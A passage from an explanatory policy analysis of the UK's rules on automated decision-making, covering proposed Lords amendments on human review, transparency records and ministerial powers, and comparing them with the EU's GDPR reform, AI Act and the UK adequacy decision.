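*Briefing* (delli Santi, 2025), written for the Open Rights Group, recommended extending the Article 22 rights to partly automated decisions. Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to cover "predominantly" automated decisions. He said the government replied that such decisions inherently involve meaningful human oversight. The Act already covers any that do not, so the amendment would mainly help people whose reviewer had real influence but relied heavily on a score.

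This would reduce the incentive to exaggerate a reviewer's role, because the controller would owe safeguards either way. In the invented lender's week of 1,000 applications, underwriters examined 170 files properly. If the lender had to offer safeguards to all 170 applicants, one in ten asked for a review and each review took half an hour, the extra work would be 8.5 hours a week. The lender might also dismiss the underwriters, since employing them would no longer exempt it from offering safeguards. "Predominantly" would need a definition too, and it is hard to measure what share of a decision came from a score.

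Several proposals for a statutory standard address reviewers who lack the knowledge or authority to disagree. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the Act to define the human involved in a decision as someone with "the necessary competence and authority to understand and alter" it. Hansard's *Report (1st Day) (Continued)* (2025) records that Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, proposed a similar requirement for the person who intervenes after a decision. The Public Law Project wanted a minimum standard that ministers could not lower by regulation.

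The standard would cost fairly little for controllers that already train their staff, and more for those that buy scores whose method the supplier keeps secret. But none of the three versions mentions time or attention. In the ICO's case study, the manager who only glanced at red-rated applicants was trained and could open every answer. She might have met a test of competence and authority while doing almost nothing for those applicants. Baroness Kidron supported an amendment that would have stopped controllers from avoiding the rules by adding "trivial human elements". It addressed the problem more directly, but a court would still have had to decide what was trivial.

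A legal duty to publish would address secrecy. Central government departments must already publish records of their algorithmic tools, but this is required by policy, not statute. Ministers pointed out that a department cannot get funding for a relevant tool until it commits to publishing a record. The Public Law Project replied that this does not cover older or cheaper tools, and that nobody has explained what happens if a department breaks its commitment. It cited Canada, where a similar internal requirement had produced 25 published assessments by February 2025, while an independent register listed 303 tools. The gap is large, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same systems.

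Baroness Freeman, a crossbench peer, showed that published records can also be uninformative. One UK record named the methods used to test an algorithm but gave no results, and linked to a page she could not open. Another reported average precision of 43.5% from the supplier's own test environment. She wanted public bodies to publish realistic, regularly updated results. When asked whether they would have to, the minister, Lord Vallance, replied that there was a requirement, referred to the existing principle of transparency and said he expected the government to publish as much as it could.

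Regular testing and publication would take staff time, and publishing some details could help people evade fraud controls. Public bodies would also need to choose carefully which results to report. Baroness Freeman suggested reporting how often a system gives the same outcome as a human assessor, but a system that copies biased assessors could score well on that measure. Her amendment covered only public bodies, so it would not have helped the warehouse applicant. Lord Clement-Jones's separate bill, described in Westminster Brief's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, would also have required public authorities to carry out impact assessments, which is closer to Green's idea of examining a tool before use.

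The Public Law Project wanted to remove ministers' power to define what counts as a "similarly significant" effect. This would prevent a future government from quietly reducing the number of decisions that need safeguards, and would cost controllers and public bodies almost nothing at first. But ministers would lose a quick way to extend protection, for example by declaring that a new form of automated pricing has a significant effect. A better compromise would let ministers add decisions to the rules by regulation but require an Act of Parliament to remove them.

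The Lords agreed to none of the amendments on automated decision-making, and the government promised a code of practice instead. A code can explain what reviewers should do, but as the joint letter argued, it cannot restore the prohibition or limit the powers the Act gives ministers.

### Is the EU moving in the same direction?

The GDPR still prohibits significant decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which such decisions are allowed. The list would keep the same three situations, but a controller could rely on the contract one even if a person could have made the decision.

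A retailer in Manchester that uses software to sift 900 job applications can rely on legitimate interests if it offers the safeguards. In Dublin, it would need one of the three exceptions, and a rejected applicant could argue that automation was unnecessary because people can read application forms. The Commission's proposal would weaken that argument and bring EU law closer to the UK's, but the retailer still could not rely on legitimate interests alone.

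Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, organisations that use such systems in recruitment or to assess creditworthiness must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. UK law has no such requirement. The EU rule is close to the standard Labour proposed in opposition, and it has the same weakness, which is that those people may not look at the files.

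Critics also warned that the reform could endanger the EU's adequacy decision, its finding that the UK protects personal data well enough for data to flow there without extra safeguards. An amendment in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* would have required ministers to assess that risk before the EU's next review. The ICO predicted that the changes "should not present a risk". The Commission renewed the decision in December 2025, after the Act had passed, until December 2031.

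The renewal supports the ICO's prediction but does not settle whether the reform weakened human oversight. The Commission had to decide whether UK law as a whole offered protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, which does not require identical rules on automated decisions. In its opinion on the renewal, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, drew attention to UK ministers' new powers to change data protection rules, including those on automated decisions, by regulation. It asked the Commission to monitor areas where UK law might diverge from EU law. The Commission can suspend or repeal the decision if protection falls too far, so a UK government that used Article 22D to exempt large numbers of decisions would also have to consider the effect on data transfers.
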